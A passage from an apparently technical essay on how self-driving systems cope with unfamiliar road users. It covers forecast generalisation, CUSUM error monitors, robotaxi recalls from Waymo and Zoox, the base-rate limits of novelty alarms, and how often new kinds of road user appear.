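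When the models moved from Waymo's data to Argoverse 2, the error at the end of the forecast rose by 49.1% for the best version of EP and 74.1% for QCNet. EP had the smallest increase, partly because its error on Waymo's data was already higher, at 0.80 m against 0.70 m for QCNet. On Argoverse 2 the two were almost level, at about 1.20 m and 1.21 m. Matching a model 22 times its size is still a good result for EP, although the researchers had to limit how much of each scene QCNet received because they were short of memory.

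When EP was instead trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo's data, its average error fell by 1.9%. Yao and colleagues had expected the larger Waymo dataset to be better for training, but it was clearly worse for EP and QCNet. More training data from one source therefore does not necessarily prepare a forecaster for data from another. They suggest that Waymo's recordings contain less noise and that their method of aligning the datasets made Waymo's forecasting task easier, but they leave the question open.

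Building in the equations for how a car steers also helped prediction in new cities. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined these equations with a neural network in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. After training in Pittsburgh, their model had an average error of 0.90 m on recordings from Boston and Singapore, compared with 1.04 m for the next best method. In a separate comparison, removing the equations raised the error from 0.85 m to 1.01 m.

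Such structure would help with a new kind of actor only if the actor moves as the structure assumes. The steering equations tie a vehicle's turning to its forward speed and the distance between its axles. That holds for a car in any city, but a pedestrian can step sideways. An e-scooter rider may steer much like a vehicle, then get off and walk. Ivanovic and colleagues used a motion model without such constraints for every road user because they could not be sure of anyone's category. EP's assumption that paths are smooth is also fairly safe, since nearly anything on a street moves that way.

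### New places and new actors

None of these tests withholds a type of actor from training:

| Test | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Stoler and colleagues, closed-world | Combinations of known situations |
| Stoler and colleagues, open-world | At least one part of the situation |
| Yao and colleagues | The dataset, with its own places, sensors and choice of scenes |
| Zong and colleagues | The city |
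| Ivanovic and colleagues | Nothing withheld, but labels are uncertain |

LongComp gives the forecaster the type of actor as an input, and the model has trained on every type that appears in the test. The 14.7% rise therefore does not show how large the error would be for an actor new to the model, as the first e-scooter riders were. In the worked example, a wrong category made the forecast about 80% too short.

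Researchers could run the missing test with Waymo's existing dataset, which labels vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separately. They could train a forecaster on scenes without cyclists, then give it cyclists labelled as pedestrians. If the error grew with the cyclist's speed, the forecaster would be relying too much on the label.

### Adding up forecast errors

A vehicle can also check its forecasts as it drives by comparing them with the road user's observed position moments later. This works even when the classifier has no correct label for that road user.

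A single large error may be only a tracking glitch, so a monitor needs a way to accumulate evidence. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the classical method. At each step it adds the new error e to a running total S, after subtracting an allowance k for ordinary errors, and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose k is 1.0 m, h is 2.0 m and the errors jump at the third step:

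| Step | Error | Error minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 m | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 m | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 m | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 m | 0.7 | 2.1 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at the fifth step, which is the third with a large error. A single error of 1.8 m among errors of 0.4 m would raise the total to 0.8, and the total would return to zero two steps later.

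The 25 km/h rider would cause errors of about this size. If the forecaster uses a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, its forecast 0.3 seconds ahead is wrong by (6.94 − 1.4) × 0.3 = 1.7 m. Errors involving slow movement are harder to catch. If the software predicts that a person will stand still, as in Tempe, but the person walks at 1.5 m/s, the error over the same interval is only 0.45 m, which is below the allowance. Checking forecasts one second ahead would raise that error to 1.5 m, but the monitor would then have to wait a second for each result.

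### A monitor for easy and difficult traffic

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) adapts CUSUM to traffic in which the normal size of forecast errors keeps changing. An allowance for error that suits a quiet motorway would cause constant alarms at a busy junction. In three driving datasets, Guo and Su found that errors fell into a low group and a high group, with the high group making up between 5.9% and 42.3% of the errors, depending on the dataset and the forecaster.

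Their monitor first estimates which group the current error belongs to, then updates a separate total with a separate threshold for that group. In place of e − k, it adds a log-likelihood ratio:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here f(e) is the probability density of an error of size e in normal operation, and g(e) is its density after a shift. The simple rule is the special case in which both are normal distributions with the same spread, since the logarithm is then proportional to e minus the midpoint of their means. With means of 0.4 m and 1.6 m, the midpoint is 1.0 m, the allowance used above.

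Guo and Su compared their monitor with a standard CUSUM that uses one distribution for all traffic. They measured the worst-case average delay before an alarm and the average time between false alarms, both in time steps. They reported the time between false alarms as a logarithm, which the table converts into steps.

| How traffic moves between low and high errors | Delay, standard | Delay, new | Between false alarms, standard | Between false alarms, new |
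|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in one group | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Next group depends on the current one | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| No fixed pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

The new monitor was faster and raised fewer false alarms in every case. Its advantage was largest in the two middle rows, which Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. For the last row they report a 14.6% shorter delay, but their own figures give 6.5%. At ten steps a second, a common recording rate, a delay of 11.2 steps is 1.1 seconds. A false alarm every 2,200 steps is one every four minutes or slightly less, which is still far too often for a car to brake hard at every alarm.

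These figures also depend on giving the monitor the distribution of errors after the shift, which nobody would know for a new kind of road user. In a separate test, the delay was 8.2 steps with that distribution and 12.4 steps with only the assumption that errors would rise by a fixed amount. The false alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases. By the paper's definition, that would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of steps in the table. The 0.035 may measure something else, such as the share of runs with a false alarm.

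The shifts were also artificial, because Guo and Su altered the recorded tracks of existing road users, within the limits of how vehicles can move, to make the forecasts fail. This gives an exact starting time for measuring delay, but it tests manipulated movement by familiar actors. A rider whom the model expects to move at walking pace might produce a clearer signal, provided the monitor follows each road user separately. If it averaged over 20 road users, the rider's 1.7 m error would add less than 10 cm to the average error.

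Sorting errors into two groups could also hide a new actor. The monitor assigns the group by the size of the current error alone, so it may attribute large errors around an e-scooter rider to ordinary difficult traffic and compare them with an already high level. In a busy city centre, where e-scooters are common, a new actor's errors would have to be larger to stand out.

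## Robotaxis from 2024 to 2026

Guo and Su had to alter recorded tracks to make forecasts fail, but driverless robotaxis encounter unfamiliar situations in ordinary traffic. US operators must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The companies write these reports themselves and keep them short, but most include enough detail to tell whether an incident involved a new category of actor, a known category in an unfamiliar role, pose or place, or a known category under changed conditions. Only one of the incidents below plausibly involved a new category. In several others, the software had detected what mattered and then lost track of it or responded badly.

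### A delivery robot on a crosswalk

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right at a Los Angeles junction hit a sidewalk delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560* (2025), the car had a green light and its turn signal on. The robot entered the crosswalk against a steady red hand signal and stopped in the leftmost lane. The car kept turning into the rightmost lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 mph.

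TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot reaches the kerb, backs up slightly to correct its course and heads for the ramp, where the Waymo car hits it. The car had no passengers. The person who posted the video said that the robot had run a red light, but TechCrunch could not tell from the footage. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA supports that claim, though Waymo had an interest in the robot being at fault. TechCrunch reported no damage, while Waymo reported damage to both machines.

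When TechCrunch asked whether the car had detected the robot, a Waymo spokesperson said that the system had correctly observed an inanimate object. The spokesperson added that the software adjusts its behaviour to the type of road user and drives more cautiously around children and pedestrians.

"Inanimate object" is a reasonable label for judging how bad a collision would be, since hitting the robot was unlikely to hurt anyone, but a poor one for predicting what the robot will do next. A parked van and a fallen mattress are also inanimate, but only the robot is likely to set off across a lane without a driver. Uber's software made an extreme version of this mistake in Tempe by predicting that anything it labelled "other" would stay still. Waymo's reply doesn't show that its software did the same, because "inanimate object" may be the spokesperson's summary rather than a category in the software.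 The car also braked hard before the impact, so it did respond once the robot moved.

The robot's pause made its motion harder to forecast, because a forecast based on observed speed would leave a stopped robot where it was. Monitoring forecast errors would not help, because a forecast of no movement would have been correct until the robot started again. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, it would then cross a 3 m lane in two seconds. A forecaster trained on pedestrians can learn that people who stop halfway across a road usually carry on. To predict the same of a delivery robot, it needs either examples of delivery robots or a cautious rule that anything seen moving may move again.

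Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was its normal practice at crossings, and that none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. The robot's next move may therefore have depended on a person the car could not observe.

Of these incidents, this one comes closest to involving a new kind of actor, but delivery robots may not have been new to Waymo's software. Serve's robots were already on Los Angeles sidewalks, and Waymo has not disclosed whether its software had a category for delivery robots or had been trained on them.

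### A fallen rider beside a Zoox robotaxi

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider again. The rider's injuries from the collision were minor. Zoox paused its driverless operations everywhere, updated the software on 21 May and filed a recall of 270 vehicles the next day, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

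In the filing, Zoox says its vehicle may drive off without continuing to detect a vulnerable road user lying at certain spots immediately beside it. The fault occurs when the vehicle is stopped, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 m/s (about 1 mph).

The e-scooter had little to do with this fault, since by Zoox's description the software could equally have lost track of a pedestrian who had tripped. The incident therefore involved a known kind of actor in an unfamiliar pose and place. Adding thousands of labelled e-scooter riders to the training data would probably not have prevented it, because riders in such datasets are nearly always upright and some distance away.

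A novelty score would probably not have helped either, because the system could stop detecting the person altogether, leaving nothing to score. A better safeguard would be for the software to remember the person's last known position and treat it as occupied until the sensors confirm that the space is clear, since a person lying beside a stopped vehicle cannot have gone far. Zoox has not published how its update works, so it may do something like this or may only detect people better at close range.

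Zoox says the risk does not arise at higher speeds because losing track of a person is highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving, and because a separate system detects impacts and notifies the remote staff who guide the vehicles. The filing does not specify what that system did on 8 May, when the rider had just hit the vehicle.

### Stopped school buses

A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other vehicles must stop until it has finished. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had come out of a side street and passed in front of a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Two months later, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

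In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses. But the software also has features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. In some cases the software determined that the car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. These features existed before the fault, which appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

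None of the three kinds of novelty fits this well. A bus with its stop arm out has a special role, since it changes the rules for everyone nearby, but it's an ordinary sight on school days, and the car had recognized enough to yield. The new element was the software, so a detector that compared camera images with the training data would have had nothing unusual to flag. Waymo found the fault by monitoring its fleet, when engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

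Waymo's school bus violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin district counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it of a remedy, and asked the company to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading.

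Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the query document, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Citations are an incomplete measure, because a car can break the law without getting a ticket. NHTSA's document lists eight citations from the Austin district, fewer than half the violations the district documented.

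Most incidents came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence against the fix than it appears. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, including roughly 40 weeks of school. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, a fix that halved the weekly rate would still leave about two-thirds of the incidents after it (20 for every 9 before). The incidents after the fix do show that it was incomplete, or that the cars were also passing buses for some other reason.

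### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo decided on a recall in June, and its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. The cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and between the cones marking off a lane in the Bay Area.

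Cones, signs and barriers are all familiar objects, and a detector that scored them one at a time might rate each one as normal. The car has to work out that together they mean a lane it would normally use is closed. Roadworks are closest to a known category in an unfamiliar place, although they are not rare.

Waymo gives two causes, which may occur together: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A reliable novelty alarm might help when the software fails to recognize the zone, but it would add little when the car recognizes the zone and enters it to avoid another hazard.

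The update addressed both causes. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This is a sensible response because it doesn't require a confident detection. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. At about the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol vehicle that was running a traffic break. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* (Hogan) describes a traffic break as a moving roadblock in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

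The traffic break is a clear example of a known kind of actor, a police car, in an unfamiliar role. Hogan was confused by one the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. People can often do this without knowing the rule, since a police car swerving with its lights on is reason enough to stay back. A similar default in software would have been enough here, without requiring the car to identify the manoeuvre.

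California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. A few days later, Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the country. On 19 November, it filed a recall over closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the entries to unusual circumstances, knows of no collisions or injuries from them, and is still working on a remedy. The cars are staying off freeways until the remedy is ready.

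### An officer who went out of view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall came after a collision. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

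An officer directing traffic is another known category in an unfamiliar role. If the press accounts are accurate, the software recognized the officer and obeyed the signal, which was the difficult part. It then seems to have stopped following the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. The Zoox vehicle also lost track of a person who was still there, but for a different reason.

A car can't rely only on following the last instruction until another replaces it, because the officer may have left or the traffic lights may be working again. Hogan adds the case of someone who is not a police officer waving a car through a red light. A better score for unusual images would not determine how long an instruction should last or who can give one, since these are questions about traffic rules and human behaviour.

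In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to drive through. Of these recalls, this one comes closest to involving a known category under changed conditions, although a road is not an actor.

### Vehicle counts and crash rates

Most press reports on these recalls lead with a vehicle count, and the counts do not always agree:

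| Recall | Vehicles | Source of the count | Events described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, fallen rider, May 2025 | 270 | Federal filing | 1 |
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Federal filing | 12 citations |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Federal filing | 13 entries |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Press accounts of the filing | 11 entries |
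| Waymo, manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Press accounts of the filing | 1 collision |

Rivers gives a figure of 4,488 robotaxis for both November recalls, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, gives the same figure for the closed-lane recall. The Machine Record's incident-register entry, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, cites a report that put the number at 3,871. The June filing has the same figure, so 3,871 was probably carried over from that recall by mistake. The larger number also fits better with Rivers's description of the November recalls as covering both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, since the June recall covered only the fifth.

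These counts don't measure how often something went wrong. A recall covers every vehicle that runs the affected software, whether or not it ever made the error, and the filings list the share with the defect as 100%. The event counts don't give a rate either, because the filings don't include the cars' freeway miles or how many stopped school buses they met. Going by the vehicle counts, Waymo's fleet also grew by nearly half between the school-bus recall and the November 2026 recalls, so incidents could rise by a similar proportion with no change in how the cars drive.

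Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers are very favourable. In a statement to The Robot Report about the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", a reduction of about 92%. Rivers cites a more recent company claim, from September 2026, of 95% fewer serious crashes. Such figures depend on the human benchmark, which has to match the cities and types of road where the cars drive and allow for minor crashes that people never report. The benchmark would have to be about 12 times too high to account for the whole difference in pedestrian injuries, which seems unlikely. The incidents above are therefore not evidence that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

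A good average is compatible with poor performance in rare situations, however. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fleet crashes at 5% of the human rate on 99% of its miles and at three times the human rate on the remaining 1%, where something unfamiliar happens:

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.08

The fleet as a whole would still have 92% fewer crashes than human drivers. To measure performance with unfamiliar actors, a company would have to define those encounters and then report them separately.

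Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving through a closed lane without hitting anyone. None of the 11 closed-lane entries ended in a collision, but that is mildly reassuring at best. If each entry had an independent 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

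### What the public record leaves out

None of these documents shows whether a novelty signal fired, or whether the cars had one. The crash report on the delivery robot gives the speed, the weather, the lighting of the signals and the movements of both machines, but no label, confidence or forecast from the car's software. It lists what the car hit as "Other, see Narrative". Waymo's remark about an inanimate object is the nearest thing to a published label in any of these cases. The recall reports describe faults in a sentence or two, such as "failing to recognize the construction zone". That phrase could describe any of three faults, each needing a different fix: the software was wrong with high confidence, it had low confidence and the car drove on anyway, or an alarm fired and the planner did not act on it.

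Investigators can publish much more detail, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash when it released the software's labels and forecasts for the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB is now investigating Waymo's school-bus incidents and, separately, a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Its reports could include the same kind of data. Even complete logs of every incident would show only part of how these cars handle unfamiliar actors, because when a car flags something strange and slows down in time, there is usually no crash to report.

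## What a novelty alarm is worth and what a vehicle should do with it

A car that reacted to every alarm from a novelty detector would nearly always be reacting to something familiar, because unknown kinds of road user are so rare. Suppose one road user in 10,000 is of an unknown kind, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of known ones. Then:

share of alarms that are real = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

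About one alarm in 530 is real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.95/9,999, or about one in 10,500.

The 95% detection rate is optimistic. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, softmax confidence detected only about a third of unknown images when it wrongly flagged 5% of known ones. At that detection rate, about one alarm in 1,500 would be real.

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and the true share will vary between cities and over time. In the table, the detection rate stays at 95% and only the frequency of unknown kinds changes.

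| Road users of an unknown kind | Real alarms, with 5% false alarm rate | False alarm rate needed for half to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 105,000 |

AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% detection do not depend on how rare the unknowns are, so a detector can score well on a benchmark and still have this problem.

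The argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from two break-ins. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 and perfect detection, a third of the alarms would still be false. With 70% detection, 42% of them would be false. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The same is true in the driving example. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only from one in 530 to one in 500, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about one in 260.

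Axelsson also thought that security staff would soon learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. Developers of vehicle software may respond to false alarms by raising the threshold or delaying the reaction, as Uber did when it suppressed braking for one second.

### Why extra video frames add little

A detector could wait to raise an alarm until it has flagged several frames of video. If the frames were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to one in 8,000 (0.05³) and still catch 86% of unknown road users. About 41% of alarms would then be real.

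But successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, from almost the same angle. If a long raincoat makes a pedestrian look unusual in one frame, it will probably do so a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false flag, each following frame has a 90% chance of producing another. Three in a row would then occur for 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%, of known road users, barely below the 5% for a single frame. Waiting removes brief glitches, such as a reflection, and provides more information if the car gets closer, the person turns, or the movement differs from the forecast.

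Developers also need to count alarms by road user or by hour instead of by frame. Axelsson made a similar adjustment for intrusion detection. He estimated that an intrusion affects about ten log records, so he grouped a day's million records into 100,000 events. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 then meant about one false alarm a day.

### The cost of braking for nothing

A car that passed 1,000 road users an hour would have about 50 false alarms an hour with the 5% detector. If it braked hard at each one, it would endanger the people behind it.

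Two April 2024 crashes involving Zoox test cars with safety drivers show how unnecessary braking can lead to a collision. According to the chronology Zoox later filed with NHTSA, a car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), a car could overreact to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the car's light had just turned green.

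NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Its closing report, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), found that cars running Zoox's system had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025, four months after it finished updating them. The company had initially viewed neither fault as a defect, because the situations were rare and the severity was low.

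The crashes are evidence that any false alarm can lead to a crash when the vehicle responds by braking hard. Nothing in these documents suggests that a novelty alarm caused the braking, and cyclists and motorcyclists are ordinary road users. The crashes also don't show that Zoox's cars braked too readily overall, since the documents don't give the number of collisions that hard braking prevented.

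How strongly a car should react depends on the chance P that the alarm is real. A reaction is worthwhile if:

P × harm avoided when the alarm is real > (1 − P) × cost when it is false

When only one alarm in 530 is real, reacting is justified only if the harm avoided in the real case is more than about 530 times the harm done by a needless reaction. Hard braking in traffic probably doesn't meet this standard, but easing off the accelerator may, because a false alarm would then delay the vehicle by only a second or two.

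### Catching errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that spotting new data is the wrong goal altogether. The purpose of a runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while the system is in use, is to catch the model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = all inputs x for which f(x) is the correct answer

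A perfect monitor would reject all inputs outside that scope and no others. A perfect novelty detector would still reject unusual inputs that the model handles well and accept familiar-looking ones that it gets wrong. In one example, a classifier was 93.7% accurate on ordinary photographs and 80.4% accurate after a moderate change in brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

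To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the correct answer about which images were new. They tested it with two networks on 27 collections of new images, nine of which contained new categories. On those nine, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors and missed the rest because they occurred on familiar images. The share was lower for altered images of known categories.

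The 7% understates the problem for driving, because new images made up a large part of these test sets. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on known road users, and again one road user in 10,000 is of an unknown kind. Among 10,000 road users, it would make about 500 errors on known kinds and one on the unknown kind, so a perfect novelty detector would catch one error in about 500. Many of the other errors would be harmless, such as labelling a van as a truck, but labelling a pedestrian as a signpost would not be.

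Six monitors also ranked differently, and a different one seemed best, when Guérin and colleagues scored them on errors instead of novelty. One, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input only if its features fall within the ranges found in training. It was clearly the most cautious of the six at rejecting errors, but not at rejecting new data. Removing misclassified training images before setting those ranges raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in precision.

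Researchers who study monitoring have since largely accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) evaluates monitors by the errors they reject, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the view that novelty detection is at best a rough proxy for errors.

### Novelty detection as one layer

Guérin and colleagues concede that a classifier can't correctly label a road user whose category it doesn't have, so every correct novelty alarm about a new kind of road user also catches a labelling error. Their experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that novelty detection isn't enough on its own.

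A monitor tuned to known errors has the opposite weakness. It may learn to detect when a model is uncertain whether something is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but still accept a confident label for something that is neither. In the EEG study described earlier, combining confidence with a novelty score worked better than using either alone.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, also treats monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as separate tasks. An image of a runway can look normal and produce a confident position estimate even though the network has not picked up the features it usually relies on. The paper proposes rejecting the estimate in that case. A car could similarly check a "pedestrian" label, but the idea has the most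 direct support for landing systems.

Combining alarms helps most when they rely on different evidence. Suppose an image score and a monitor of forecast errors each have 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to trigger would catch 90% of unknown road users and wrongly flag one known road user in 400, so about one alarm in 29 would be real, compared with one in 530 for either alone. Errors in judging appearance and movement are more independent than errors across successive frames, though fog could affect both, and a forecast monitor can't help with a new actor that hasn't moved yet.

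### Choosing a response

An alarm is useful only if the car has a suitable response, and each response depends on something that may be missing:

| Response | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Enough distance ahead, room behind and somewhere safe to stop | Can block traffic or cause a rear-end crash |
| Avoid any obstacle, whatever its class | A sensor that registers the object and a forecast from its observed movement | Cannot anticipate behaviour that depends on what the object is |
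| Ask a remote human | A working connection, time to wait and few enough alarms | Too slow for most moving hazards |
| Restrict where the system operates | Knowledge of where or when the problem occurs | New actors can appear in permitted areas |
| Collect data and retrain | Recordings, labels and tests of the new software | Does nothing for the first encounter |

Slowing down early is a suitable response to a weak alarm because it improves safety with little downside. Reducing speed from 20 to 17 m/s shortens the braking distance at 7 m/s² from about 29 m to 21 m and gives the sensors longer to observe the object. Avoiding obstacles regardless of class needs no alarm, so it also works for unknown actors that a novelty detector misses. But the car must not assume, as Uber's software did, that an unidentified object will stay still.

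Remote help depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At 50 false alarms an hour and one minute each, a single car would keep one person busy for most of the hour. If half the alarms were real, the same car would raise an alarm about every five hours, and one person could in principle cover some 300 cars. Speed also limits remote help, since a car at 20 m/s travels 200 m in the ten seconds a person might need to understand the scene. A remote human is therefore most useful once the car has stopped and can't plan a way forward.

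A Zoox robotaxi used several of these responses in June 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the empty vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out. Zoox strengthened its measures to keep vehicles away from fires and began work on an update to detect heavy smoke better. Nobody was hurt, but the vehicle responded only after entering the scene. The incident also involved a changed condition, smoke, rather than a new kind of actor.

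Zoox had also combined several responses after the braking crashes. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) lists updated software for the test fleet, operating measures for the robotaxis, and extra training for safety drivers and remote staff.

Retraining is the only response in the table that can turn an unknown actor into a known one. False alarms also do the least harm here, because a wrongly flagged recording wastes an annotator's time but doesn't make a vehicle brake. The fleet can save only the most unusual cases. However, a new version needs testing on everything the old one could do, as Waymo's school-bus fault after a software release showed.

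### How often new kinds appear

Developers can estimate how often a fleet will meet a kind of actor it has never recorded. The Good–Turing estimator, introduced earlier for new labels, estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as the share of observations so far whose kind appears exactly once. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

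This works because removing one observation from the data leaves no others of its kind only when that kind occurred exactly once. The share of observations that would have been new is therefore the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of observations.

If a fleet has recorded a million road users and 40 kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 40/1,000,000, or one new kind per 25,000 road users. A car that meets 1,000 road users an hour would meet a new kind about every 25 hours. With a base rate of one in 25,000 in the earlier calculation, about one in 1,300 novelty alarms would be real.

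How rare a kind is depends on how finely kinds are divided. "Horse and rider" may appear hundreds of times, but "horse and rider at night in rain" may appear only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Classifying by activity alone gave 14 categories, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With an even finer division, they estimated that about 95% of the situations a device would meet belonged to categories with fewer than five examples. A developer could make the estimate look better by merging categories, so the division should follow differences that matter for driving, such as how an actor moves.

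Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each kind of actor by the harm an error would cause, so a rarely recorded wheelchair user would count for more than a rarely recorded delivery robot.

A related calculation gives the amount of data needed to find a kind of road user whose frequency is known. The chance of missing a kind with frequency p in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p observations. A kind that makes up one road user in a million therefore takes about three million observations. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) works out the harder case, in which a dataset must contain every category above a chosen frequency.

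Testing until the estimate looks good creates a bias, because a developer who checks repeatedly will sometimes stop on a lucky reading. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, correct for this with an upper bound that holds at every step. A developer chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and stops testing once the bound falls below ε:

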